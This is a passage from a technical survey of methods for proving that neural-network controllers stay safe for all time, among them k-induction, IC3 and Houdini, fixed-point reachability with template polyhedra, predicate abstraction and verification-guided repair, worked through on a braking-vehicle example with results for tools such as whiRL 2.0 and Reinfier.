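| 2×32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 2×40 | 114 | 0.70 | 297 | 0.66 |
| 2×48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 2×56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | timeout | 0.46 |
| 2×64 | timeout | 0.76 | timeout | 0.61 |
| 2×128 | timeout | 2.21 (disproved) | timeout | 1.43 |
| 2×256 | timeout | 1.68 | timeout | 1.18 |
| 2×512 | timeout | 3.04 | timeout | 2.30 |
| 2×1024 | timeout | 1.94 | timeout | 5.23 |

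The bridge method's running time depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. Each split halves a box along both dimensions, making four new boxes. Without noise, the 2×512 network needed 60 splits, while the 2×1024 network needed 38 and took less time. The slowest run, for the largest network with noise, made 102 splits and ended with a bridge of 307 boxes.

For the 2×128 network without noise, the algorithm disproved the candidate after 64 splits. The controller may still be safe, because the object might never reach the states from which it leaves the box, and the safe region is slightly larger than the box.

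Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, for 50 steps on the version without noise. JuliaReach needed a continuous-time model of the maze. Both tools finished every run within seconds, but NNV could not prove safety for the 2×40 and 2×512 networks, and JuliaReach could not for 2×512 and 2×1024, because the over-approximated sets extended beyond the safe region. The bridge method had proved all three networks safe for all time. Both tools did prove the 2×128 network safe for 50 steps, while the bridge method has no proof for that network, though a different candidate might work.

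A proof for all time can succeed where a proof for 50 steps fails, because an inductiveness check covers only one step and always starts from the same candidate. Errors therefore do not accumulate, and splitting can reduce the error within that step.

### Candidates and dimensions

Zhou and Tripakis wrote the candidate box by hand and used it for all the networks, so these experiments do not test a way of finding candidates. In the slides for their talk, they list discovering candidates automatically as future work.

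A single box is also a restrictive shape. For example, no single box can prove the braking vehicle safe. The box would have to contain the reachable states (10, 4) and (0, 0), so it would also contain (0, 4), where the vehicle is touching the obstacle at speed 4. The algorithm accepts unions of boxes, which are more flexible, but someone still has to choose them.

Halving a box along every dimension produces 2ⁿ boxes for n state variables. The maze has only two state variables, so each split produces 4 boxes. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the first split would produce 4,096 boxes, and splitting each of those again would produce nearly 17 million. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same 2ⁿ-way split to check learned barrier functions.

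A verifier can instead split one variable at a time, and Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which one. The verifier has already computed a linear lower bound on the quantity it must prove positive. For each variable, it multiplies the size of the coefficient in this bound by the width of the box in that direction, then splits the variable with the largest product. Variables with little influence on the result can remain unsplit. If all 12 variables matter, however, halving each still gives 4,096 boxes.

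Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a controller so that it has a certified invariant polytope, a region with flat faces. Their condition for invariance is a simple constraint on signs, and they report that the approach scales to more than 50 state variables. However, the method is for designing new controllers, and an existing network that a user must verify may not have been trained this way.

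### Putting the environment inside the verifier

Network verifiers now support more operations, as Zhou and Tripakis expected they might. AutoLIRPA is the core of a larger verifier, α,β-CROWN, which accepts any function that can be written as a computation graph of supported operations. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues list addition, multiplication, division, powers, exponentials, sines, cosines, maxima and minima, besides the usual network layers. Their first example computes a next state using the kind of sum that was an obstacle for Zhou and Tripakis, x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network.

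The graph can therefore contain both the controller and the environment. If g maps the current state to the next and the candidate invariant is a box B, the whole inductiveness check is one query, whether g(x) is in B for every x in B, and it needs no bridge or SMT solver.

Many non-deterministic environments also fit this form. Li and colleagues treat a disturbance as an extra input with a bounded range, so the verifier's guarantee covers every value in the range. In the noisy maze, c would become a third input between 0.5 and 1, and the graph would multiply it by the network's outputs. Akinwande and colleagues also represent disturbances as inputs. Their tool CLIPPER proves properties over a finite horizon, but a one-step run that starts from the candidate and treats everything outside it as unsafe would check whether the candidate is inductive.

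A joint graph can also be more precise than a bridge made of boxes. In the example with a = ReLU(1 − x), a tool that propagates linear bounds records the action as 1 − x. Adding x gives exactly 1, so a single pass proves the property that the splitting algorithm could never finish proving.

But nonlinear dynamics introduce their own approximation errors. Akinwande and colleagues measured this on a unicycle model, which multiplies speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. Bounding each product as a whole was about seven times faster than breaking it into elementary operations, but the resulting set of states was 3.3 times larger.

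The verifier also requires its input set to be a box, but many candidates are not boxes. For a candidate of the form V(x) < ρ inside a box B, Li and colleagues check that every state in B either has V(x) ≥ ρ, and so lies outside the candidate, or has a next state that satisfies the required conditions. They advise against requiring those conditions everywhere in B, which is simpler but likely to fail even for a valid candidate.

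Query languages have moved in the same direction. VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, allows assertions that add, subtract and multiply a network's inputs and outputs together, so a user can write the violation x + 0.1a > 0.95 directly into a query. Every variable must belong to a declared network, so the noise factor c can't be declared on its own. Solvers may also still be slow on constraints that combine inputs and outputs.

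The bridge is therefore no longer necessary for environments that fit into a computation graph. Checking an invariant still requires splitting and a time limit, after which α,β-CROWN returns an inconclusive result.

Checking the environment separately remains useful when the graph cannot represent it. For example, the proof for the braking vehicle requires whole-number speeds. An SMT solver can enforce this requirement, but α,β-CROWN works on boxes of real numbers and would find the counterexample at v = 0.5. The graph also cannot represent environments that specify the next state only through logical constraints, with no formula to compute it.

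Differential equations can cause similar problems. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a drone that has six state variables, can stay in the air arbitrarily long, and is controlled by a network that acts every half second. The verifier Marabou does not support differential equations, and the reachability tool CORA does not support infinite time. The study therefore replaced its goal with two simpler tasks, one over a finite horizon and one that left out the overall dynamics.

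*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) separates proofs about the network from proofs about its environment. Neural network solvers prove facts about the network, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, combines them with a proof about the environment. The work uses this division to prove safety over an infinite horizon for a system that evolves in continuous time.

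## k-induction and the extra facts that make it succeed

In the maze experiments, Zhou and Tripakis wrote their candidate invariants by hand. k-induction instead starts with the safety property itself as the candidate and looks at several steps in a row rather than one. It uses the same unrolled formula as bounded model checking, except that the run may start in any state.

### The base case and the step case

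A proof by k-induction consists of two formulas, both of which must be unsatisfiable. The base case is a bounded search over the first k states of a run:

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(s_{k−2}, s_{k−1}) ∧ (¬Safe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬Safe(s_{k−1})).

The step case describes k safe states in a row, followed by a bad one:

Safe(s₀) ∧ … ∧ Safe(s_{k−1}) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬Safe(s_k).

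If neither formula has a solution, no run reaches a bad state. If some run did, then by the base case at least k safe states would come before its first bad state. The last k of these, together with the bad state, would solve the step case, which is a contradiction.

With k = 1, the step case is the earlier consecution check, with Safe as the candidate. Larger values of k make the proof easier to find, because a counterexample to the step case must begin with a longer run of safe states. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015) note in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* that any property provable with k − 1 is also provable with k. However, the step case contains k copies of the network.

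### The loop in whiRL 2.0

Nobody knows in advance which k will work, or whether the property holds at all. The tool whiRL 2.0, which Amir and colleagues built as the successor to whiRL, therefore alternates between trying to refute the property and trying to prove it. For each k, starting with a small one, it does the following:

1. It searches for a violation within k steps of an initial state. If there is one, the property is false and the tool stops.
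2. It runs the k-induction query, which allows any starting state. If the answer is UNSAT, the property is true and the tool stops.
3. Otherwise it adds 1 to k and repeats, until it runs out of time.

A SAT answer in the second step is inconclusive if the run it describes does not begin in an initial state.

whiRL 2.0 reduces the search by tightening the bounds on the neurons and using the structure of the inputs. For example, Aurora's input is a sliding window of ten observations, so two consecutive inputs must have nine in common. The user can also mark input fields as irrelevant, which lets them take any value. If this produces a spurious counterexample, the tool returns to the original query.

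### Why the step case fails

The step case can start in a state that no run reaches. The braking vehicle, for example, starts at distance 10 with speed 4 and slows by one unit per step. If nothing limits the speed in the step case, these states make k-induction fail for every k.

The discussion of bounded search showed that a vehicle that starts at speed k, one unit short of its stopping distance, collides only at step k. For any k, the step case can therefore start at distance k(k + 1)/2 − 1 and speed k, pass through k safe states and end in a bad one. The starting states for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are (0, 1), (2, 2), (5, 3) and (9, 4). No run from (10, 4) passes through any of them, but the step case cannot exclude them, and there is another such state for every larger k.

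Adding the fact v ≤ 4 is enough to stop this. It is an inductive invariant because the speed starts at 4 and the network never raises it. It does not constrain the distance and cannot prove safety by itself, but the solver may assume it in every state of the step case. A fact used this way is called an auxiliary invariant.

The proof still fails with k = 4, because the run (9, 4), (5, 3), (2, 2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) stays within the speed limit and has four safe states before the bad one.

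*With k = 5 it succeeds.* The first state has a speed of at most 4, and the speed falls by one at each step until it reaches 0, so the fifth state has speed 0. The sixth state is at the same distance as the fifth, which is safe, so no run can have five safe states followed by a bad one. The base case also holds, since (10, 4), (6, 3), (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0) are all safe.

In general, a speed limit of V requires k = V + 1, so a limit of 100 would require a formula with 101 copies of the network. A stronger auxiliary fact reduces k. With d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, one step is enough, but finding that fact amounts to finding the whole proof.

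A proof by k-induction also defines an ordinary inductive invariant: the set of states from which every run stays safe for at least k states, counting the first. The base case shows that this set contains the initial states, and the step case shows that no transition leaves it. For the braking vehicle with v ≤ 4 and k = 5, the set contains exactly the states with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, so the proof uses the stopping distance even though nobody supplied it.

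### Auxiliary invariants in ordinary software

Software verifiers have the same problem. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler illustrate it with a short program in which a variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program adds 1 to x₁ when s = 1 and adds 1 to x₂ when s = 2. x₁ and x₂ are always equal when s returns to 1, but k-induction cannot prove this for any k. The step case can start at s = −k with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the program then increases s for k iterations without violating the property before it reaches s = 1 with unequal values.

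With the auxiliary invariant s ≥ 1, the proof succeeds at k = 4. Adding s ≤ 4 and "x₁ = x₂ unless s = 2" brings k down to 2.

Programmers rarely write down facts as obvious as s ≥ 1, so the tool has to find them. Beyer and colleagues run an interval analysis in parallel with k-induction. The analysis follows a range of possible values for each variable through the program until the ranges stop growing. Its first pass is coarse and fast. Later passes track more variables precisely, starting with those in conditions close to the possible error, and also record simple relations such as x = y + 1. After each pass, k-induction retries the step case with the new facts added.

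k-induction was tested with and without auxiliary invariants on 2,814 verification tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. Without the invariants, it solved 1,036 tasks. With invariants from a single pass of the analysis, it solved between 1,849 and 1,893, depending on the settings, and with repeated passes it solved 1,981. Adding invariants cut total processor time from 400 to 170 hours, because without them k-induction kept raising k on tasks it could never prove. The successful safety proofs needed an average k of only about 2.4.

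The extra facts must themselves be proved. Another tool, ESBMC, used a shortcut that kept some variables at their initial values in the step case. When Beyer and colleagues reimplemented this shortcut, it produced 263 wrong proofs.

Interval analysis may fail to prove even simple facts when a network controls the system. For the braking network with v between 0 and 4, it bounds the next speed only by 7, so it cannot confirm that v ≤ 4 still holds. Linear bounds prove it because they limit the next speed to 3v/4, which is at most 3.

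### Learning facts from counterexamples

Property-directed reachability, better known as IC3 after its first implementation, derives facts from failed proofs, which interval analysis does not use. In *IC3*, Somenzi and Bradley describe the result as a sequence of small, relatively easy lemmas, each derived from a counterexample to induction.

IC3 maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where F₀ is the set of initial states and each Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach within i steps. When the last set contains a state with a bad successor, IC3 tries to exclude that state with a lemma. The lemma must hold in the initial states, and every transition must preserve it, given the lemmas already found. If the state has a predecessor in the previous set, IC3 has to exclude the predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that leads back to an initial state is a real violation. If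 two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant, which completes the proof.

Excluding states one at a time would take far too long, so IC3 generalises each lemma by shortening it, which makes it exclude more states. According to Bradley, IC3 stops when no shorter version would satisfy both conditions.

We can illustrate the idea with the braking vehicle, omitting the bookkeeping for the sets Fᵢ. The state (0, 1) leads to a collision. Its predecessors, going backward, are (2, 2), (5, 3), (9, 4) and (14, 5). IC3 can describe (14, 5) by the inequalities d ≤ 14, d ≥ 14, v ≤ 5 and v ≥ 5. It can then drop the first three and exclude every state with v ≥ 5, because the vehicle starts slower than that and never speeds up. After that, it can exclude the other states in turn.

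| State to exclude | Lemma | Why every step preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 5) | v ≤ 4 | the network never raises the speed |
| (9, 4) | if v ≥ 4, then d ≥ 10 | no allowed speed leads to speed 4 |
| (5, 3) | if v ≥ 3, then d ≥ 6 | the speed was 4, so d was at least 10 and fell by 4 |
| (2, 2) | if v ≥ 2, then d ≥ 3 | from speed 3, d falls from at least 6 to at least 3; from speed 4 it stays higher |
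| (0, 1) | if v ≥ 1, then d ≥ 1 | from speed 2, d falls from at least 3 to at least 1; from higher speeds it stays higher |

Together with d ≥ 0, these lemmas imply that d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 for every speed up to 4. Each query involves only one transition, and so one copy of the network, whereas k-induction needed five. *Software Verification with PDR* (Beyer and Dangl, 2019) combines the two methods by using property-directed reachability to supply auxiliary invariants to k-induction.

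A simpler filter, Houdini, starts with a long list of guesses. It assumes all of them, removes any that fail initiation or consecution, and repeats until the remaining ones are inductive together. Suppose the guesses for the braking vehicle are v ≤ 4, d ≥ 0 and d ≥ v. The first round removes d ≥ v, because (4, 4) leads to (0, 3). Without it, d ≥ 0 fails in the second round, because (1, 2) leads to (−1, 1). Only v ≤ 4 remains, and this is the fact that k-induction needed.

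Both removed guesses hold in every reachable state, but Houdini removes them because the list lacks the facts needed to prove them. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) explains that such a guess may become provable as part of a larger set. The guesses can come from any source; in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023), a language model proposes them for ordinary program loops and Houdini filters them.

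### What exists for neural controllers

No published work appears to apply IC3, Houdini or interpolation to a closed loop with a neural network in it. Interpolation is a related method that extracts candidates from a solver's proof that a bounded search finds no violation. The table of tools in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey includes none of these methods. The only multi-step methods it lists are two based on functions from control theory and one based on temporal logic. Much of the recent work on learned policies uses reachability analysis instead, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

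Some work comes close. *ICP and IC3 with Stronger Generalization*, by Winterer, Seufert and colleagues, describes an interval-based version of IC3 inside the solver iSAT3. Some of the same researchers had earlier used iSAT3 to analyse a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, but only over short horizons.

Quantised networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, seem a natural target because a loop that combines one with a finite-state environment has finitely many states, like the circuits for which Bradley designed IC3. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) applies software model checking to such networks, but it verifies the network without an environment.

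Predicate abstraction is the method closest to IC3 that covers the whole loop. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann group states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, then compute which groups the policy can move between. If no reachable group contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe, and the reachable groups together form an inductive invariant. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that this succeeded on more problems than bounded model checking. However, the user has to supply the conditions, whereas IC3 would find them automatically.

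Slow queries probably explain part of the gap. IC3 relies on a very large number of quick checks, and in the maze experiments Z3 could take more than an hour on a single consecution check. Faster network verifiers shorten these checks, but they return bounds or a counterexample, and IC3 would still need a way to generalise from one point in a continuous space to a useful region.

One can also change the controller until k-induction succeeds. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues tried to prove a property about a docking spacecraft's progress. In many regions, their original network had counterexamples for every k they tested. They retrained it with 20 neurons per layer instead of 256 and a reward that favoured direct approaches, and k-induction then succeeded in every region with k between 1 and 12.

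### Searching for a bound

Amir and colleagues added a different kind of invariant search to whiRL 2.0. The user chooses a statement about the network's output and a set of inputs, and the tool looks for where a query changes from SAT to UNSAT. They call this semi-automated because the user still has to choose what to vary.

They used it in two ways on Aurora. For each of the last ten rate changes, Aurora reads three numbers:

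- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is changing;
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the lowest seen so far;
- the sending ratio, which is the rate of sending divided by the rate of arrival.

A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

*Algorithm 1 varies the output.* Aurora should never lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but bounded search had already shown that it sometimes does. The algorithm therefore searches for a limit on the decrease. It restricts all ten latency gradients to [−ε, ε] and all latency ratios to [1, 1 + ε], and sets all sending ratios to 1. It then checks whether the output can be b or lower, for different negative values of b. If the answer is SAT for −0.25 and UNSAT for −0.5, for example, the next query uses the midpoint, −0.375. The search stops when the two values are closer together than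 a chosen precision η. The last UNSAT value is a proved limit on how much Aurora can lower its rate under these conditions.

*Algorithm 2 varies the inputs.* Latency is still low, but packets are now being lost, so Aurora should lower its rate. This can happen in networks with small buffers, which drop packets rather than delay them. The user picks P, and the algorithm searches for a value of L such that Aurora always lowers its rate when the sending ratios lie anywhere between L and P.

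Suppose P is 9 and the query is SAT for L = 1. The first midpoint, 5, gives UNSAT, and the next two, 3 and 4, give SAT. The gap between 4 and 5 is 1, so the algorithm stops and returns 5. This would prove that Aurora lowers its rate whenever all ten sending ratios are between 5 and 9.

Each search takes a few seconds. Binary search works here because the queries are monotone: raising L shrinks the set of allowed inputs, so a query that has become UNSAT cannot become SAT again, and the answer changes only once. If the algorithm instead moved a window of fixed width, from [1, 2] to [2, 3] and so on, each query would cover different inputs, and an UNSAT answer at one position would not rule out SAT at the next.

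The bounds also showed differences between networks that seemed equally good. Amir and colleagues trained several more copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned a similar reward. Some copies failed to lower their rate only when the largest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the smallest. In others, the failures depended on the absolute values of the ratios.

### What such a bound proves

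Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of the states into two sets with no transition from the first to the second. However, each algorithm proves a statement of the form "for every input in X, the output is in Y", which concerns a single evaluation of the network, and neither checks any transitions. Zhou and Tripakis describe this condition as weaker than inductiveness and attribute its usefulness to special traits of communication systems.

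Such a statement is an inductive invariant because it holds in all states, reachable or not, so no transition can break it. But it does not restrict which states the system can reach. For the braking network, a verifier can prove that the action is −1 whenever v ≥ 1, and the vehicle still collides from (1, 2). Proving that d never becomes negative requires combining the bound with the environment relation, as the bridge method does with its output bounds for each piece of the candidate.

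A bound on one evaluation is enough when the safety property restricts only single decisions. For example, Algorithm 1 proves, for runs of any length, that Aurora never lowers its rate by more than a given amount in a single decision under excellent conditions. This property does not limit the total decrease over a run, since many small decreases can add up.

It also helps that every state of Aurora counts as initial, so a SAT answer is always a real violation in the model. In a system with fewer initial states, the verifier might find a bad decision in a state that never occurs, and we would again need an invariant to exclude that state. Because all of Aurora's states are initial, k-induction doesn't help with its safety properties, and whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction on Aurora only to prove liveness.

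### Pensieve and DeepRM

For the video streamer Pensieve, the earlier whiRL had found no run that stays at high resolution on a very poor connection, but it had to check each video length separately. Amir and colleagues proved a related property in about 20 minutes with k = 1, which again means a single evaluation in whiRL's way of counting. The query allows any number of remaining chunks, so the result holds for videos of any length.

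The proof assumes that each chunk holds four seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. In the formal statement, the last eight downloads all took the same time, which varies in steps of 0.1 seconds. This gives 111 cases, none of which mixes fast and slow downloads. The informal requirement is that Pensieve should lower the resolution, but the proof shows only that the network never ranks the highest resolution first.

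DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster with 10 processors and 10 units of memory. It either picks a job from a queue of five or waits. The earlier tool had proved that DeepRM does not choose to wait when the cluster is empty and the queue holds small jobs. It had also found cases where DeepRM fails to wait when the cluster is full.

Amir and colleagues let the resource inputs take any value and proved within seconds that, when all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always gives job 2 a higher probability than waiting, however full the cluster is. This explains both results. DeepRM's good behaviour on an empty cluster does not show that it takes free resources into account, and it fails on a full cluster whenever the queued jobs are identical. This proof, too, covers a single evaluation of the network, which is enough because each requirement concerns a single decision.

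### Reinfier

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) generalizes this kind of search in a tool called Reinfier. The user writes a property with one or more open parameters in a small language, DRLP, and Reinfier looks for breakpoints, the values at which the result changes between "proven" and "falsified". With several parameters, it steps through the values of all but one and runs a binary search on the last. It passes each query to an existing verifier, such as Marabou or Verisig.

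Reinfier improves on the earlier algorithms in two details. It checks both ends of the range before searching, whereas the published version of Algorithm 2 assumes that the query is UNSAT at P and would return P even if every query were SAT. When a query fails, Reinfier also moves to the parameter value in the counterexample instead of the midpoint, which can save queries.

Yang and colleagues' training method, Reintrainer, uses the breakpoints during training. Suppose the network's output should be positive whenever its input is. If the strongest provable bound on the output is first "greater than −5" and later "greater than −2", the network still violates the requirement but is getting closer. Reintrainer uses the remaining gap to the requirement to adjust the rewards, and repeats training and verification until the verifier proves every property.

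## Growing a set of reachable states until it stops

A fixed-point computation builds an inductive invariant from the initial states, without first guessing a candidate. It starts with the initial set X₀ and computes a set X₁ that contains every successor of the states in X₀, then a set X₂ that contains every successor of the states in X₁, and so on. Finite-horizon reachability does the same but stops after a fixed number of steps. A fixed-point computation stops when a new set X_k lies inside the union of the earlier ones, because no state in that union then has a successor outside it.

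The union of X₀, …, X_{k−1} is then an inductive invariant. It contains the initial states. Any successor of a state in X_i lies in X_{i+1}, and the union contains X_{i+1} even when i = k−1, because X_k lies inside the union. If the union contains no bad state, the system is safe for all time.

If the successor sets were exact, the union would be the set of reachable states. Li and colleagues note that exact sets are generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and a neural network controls the system, so tools compute over-approximations.

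### The braking vehicle in boxes

Suppose the braking vehicle can start at any distance d from 10 to 12 and any whole-number speed v from 0 to 4. For each box of states, the tool computes the smallest box that contains all their successors. The lowest new distance comes from the lowest old distance and the highest speed.

| Set | d | v |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 10 to 12 | 0 to 4 |
| X₁ | 6 to 12 | 0 to 3 |
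| X₂ | 3 to 12 | 0 to 2 |
| X₃ | 1 to 12 | 0 to 1 |
| X₄ | 0 to 12 | 0 |
| X₅ | 0 to 12 | 0 |

X₅ equals X₄, so the computation stops. No box contains a negative distance. The lowest distances in the union at speeds 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. These are the stopping distances v(v + 1)/2, which the computation found without any hint.

The union also contains states that no run visits, such as (9, 3). A vehicle at speed 3 either started at that speed, with d at least 10, or slowed down from speed 4, which leaves d at 8 or less. But a vehicle at (9, 3) could still stop in time, so including it does not invalidate the proof.

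### Precision, merging and widening

The proof depends on keeping the five boxes separate, because any single box around them also contains (0, 4), from which the vehicle collides.

Merging sets is still useful because a controller with two actions can split every set in two at each step, giving up to 2ᵏ sets after k steps. But merging can make the proof fail. If the tool merged all the boxes so far into one after every step, the top speed would stay at 4, and the lower end of d would go 10, 6, 2, −2 and keep falling.

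A single imprecise step can have the same effect. If a tool records only that the network's action lies between −1 and 0, and not which action belongs to which speed, the top speed again never falls.

In both cases the computation would also run forever. Widening forces it to stop by dropping any bound that keeps moving. In the merged version of the braking example, this leaves d ≤ 12 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 4, which is inductive but includes collisions. Widening works better when the moving bound is irrelevant to safety. For example, the distance a car has travelled grows forever, but a proof that the car keeps clear of the one in front does not need a limit on that distance.

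### Template polyhedra

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presented the first method for proving unbounded-time safety of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks. The method represents sets of reachable states as unions of template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of directions. For each direction δ, the polyhedron has one constraint, ⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ, where ρ is the largest value that ⟨δ, x⟩ takes on the set to be enclosed. For two state variables d and v, the directions d, −d, v and −v give a box, and adding the sums and differences of the variables gives an octagon.

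Other directions give faces with other slopes. For whole-number speeds from 0 to 4, a single polyhedron can replace the five boxes of the braking example. Besides the limits d ≤ 12 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 4, it needs the constraints

d ≥ 0, d ≥ v, d ≥ 2v − 1, d ≥ 3v − 3 and d ≥ 4v − 6.

Bacci and colleagues consider networks that choose from a finite list of actions by picking the one with the highest output. To compute the successors of a polyhedron, the tool treats each action and each case of the plant's dynamics (a ball in the air or a ball hitting the ground, for example) separately. For each direction δ, it then maximises ⟨δ, x′⟩ over all next states x′ that can follow from a state in the polyhedron where the network picks that action. It represents any sensor errors and disturbances as additional variables with bounded ranges.

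This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent the ReLU neurons. For a neuron with input u and output z, the program contains a switch s, which is 0 or 1, and the constraints

0 ≤ z − u ≤ Ms and 0 ≤ z ≤ M(1 − s),

where M is a number too large for the neuron to exceed. If s = 0, then z = u, and if s = 1, then z = 0 and u cannot be positive. This describes the network exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, the tool divides the relevant variables into a grid, bounds the result in each cell by interval arithmetic and adds the resulting table to the program.

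An adaptive cruise control shows why the choice of template matters. The controlled car follows another car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and at each step the network either accelerates or brakes by 1 metre per second squared. Boxes bound the two positions separately and not the gap between the cars, so they soon include states where the cars crash. Octagons bound the gap, but they also bound the positions, which grow forever, so no new set ever lies inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that bounds the gap and the difference in speed but not the positions, which has the same effect as widening the positions from the start.

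The tests covered this cruise control and two other systems. In one, the network hits a ball to keep it bouncing. In the other, it pushes a cart to balance a pole, which must not tilt by more than 12 degrees. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each (32 for the ball). The time limit was 300 seconds, and the averages cover only the successful proofs.

| System | Template | Proved safe | Average steps to fixed point | Average polyhedra | Average time |
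|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

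The custom template for the cart-pole bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so it doesn't limit how far the cart can drift. Box and octagon templates over all the variables failed on every cart-pole controller.

Bacci and colleagues take the drop from 20 proofs to 5 as a sign that few cruise controllers stay safe with sensor errors. But their procedure cannot show that a controller is unsafe, so some of the 17 controllers it did not prove safe may still be safe.

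They also tried a simpler approach. It computes, from the network alone, the range of observations for which the network can output each action, then uses these ranges in place of the network. This failed on every controller. The ranges lose the connection between individual states and actions, as in the imprecise step above.

The full method still needs a person to supply the template, although one template per system was enough for many controllers. It may also never reach a fixed point.

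### Groups of states defined by conditions

Predicate abstraction avoids endless growth. It uses n conditions to divide the states into at most 2ⁿ groups, so a set of groups can't keep growing forever. But the groups may be too coarse to prove anything.

For the braking vehicle that starts at (10, 4), the conditions v ≥ 1, v ≥ 2, v ≥ 3, v ≥ 4 and v ≥ 5, together with d ≥ 0, d ≥ 1, d ≥ 3, d ≥ 6 and d ≥ 10, are enough to prove safety. Without d ≥ 3, the reachable state (3, 2) is grouped with (1, 2), from which the vehicle collides. The analysis then wrongly reports that a collision is possible.

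Deciding whether the policy can move from one group to another takes most of the computing time. Vinzent and colleagues found in 2022 that sending these queries to Z3 with the whole network encoded was too slow to be practical. Their faster version treats the integer state variables as real numbers and sends the queries to the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no transition. If it finds a solution with a fractional value, such as v = 2.5, the search splits into the cases v ≤ 2 and v ≥ 3 and runs Marabou again.

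The tests used planning problems with some random outcomes and networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. When the policy stacked six or eight blocks, the method proved every starting state safe once the conditions distinguished all the variables except the cost of moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. On a racetrack, it proved nothing until the conditions distinguished every state. Listing all reachable states was fast on the racetrack but ran out of memory on all the other problems, where bounded model checking never got beyond seven steps.

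In these experiments, a person chose the conditions. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, use a version that finds them automatically. The tool starts with one condition, which separates safe from unsafe states. When it finds a path of groups to an unsafe state, it checks whether the policy can really follow that path. If not, it adds a condition that rules the path out, such as d ≥ 3 in the braking example. There are finitely many states, so this process always ends, given enough time and memory.

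Their main addition is probability. An action can have several outcomes with known probabilities, and the environment can also make choices that have no known probabilities. Verification checks whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a limit p, even for the worst starting state and the worst choices by the environment. When p = 0, this is ordinary safety, and the reachable groups form an inductive invariant. The groups may include unsafe states if p is larger, and the proof then bounds the probability of reaching them.

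This makes counterexamples harder to check, because a counterexample is now a collection of paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. Each path may be possible by itself, but the collection is impossible if the paths need different starting states. The tool then adds conditions that separate those states.

The tool narrowed the worst-case probability to within 0.05 for 16 of 32 combinations of problem and policy, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the tool took about two hours to establish that the probability is between 0.17 and 0.19. In ten of the 16 cases, the probability is 0.95 or higher. The tool did not establish an upper limit below 0.19 for any policy, so it certified none of them as nearly safe. For the problem with a delivery truck and most of the puzzles, it could only place the probability between 0.1 and 1. General-purpose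 probabilistic model checkers solved just one of the 32 cases.

### Repairing the controller when the set touches unsafe states

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a failed fixed-point computation to find where the failure starts, then changes the controller. Its tool, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called policy cells, and take one fixed action in each. The controllers in the experiments learn by gradient descent, as ordinary neural networks do, but can be represented exactly as Boolean circuits. ReachECO therefore uses the exact action in each cell, so all the over-approximation comes from the plant.

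At each control step, ReachECO pushes boxes of states forward, splits them along the cell boundaries, and can merge boxes that fall into the same cell. It also bounds the states the system passes through between control steps and checks that none of them is unsafe.

Its fixed-point test is stricter than the one Bacci and colleagues use, because the new set must lie inside the *current* set rather than the union of all earlier sets. The current set is then inductive by itself, and the tool has already checked the steps that lead up to it. A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and returns to 0 passes the union test after four steps, but it never passes this one because each set contains a single value that differs from the one before.

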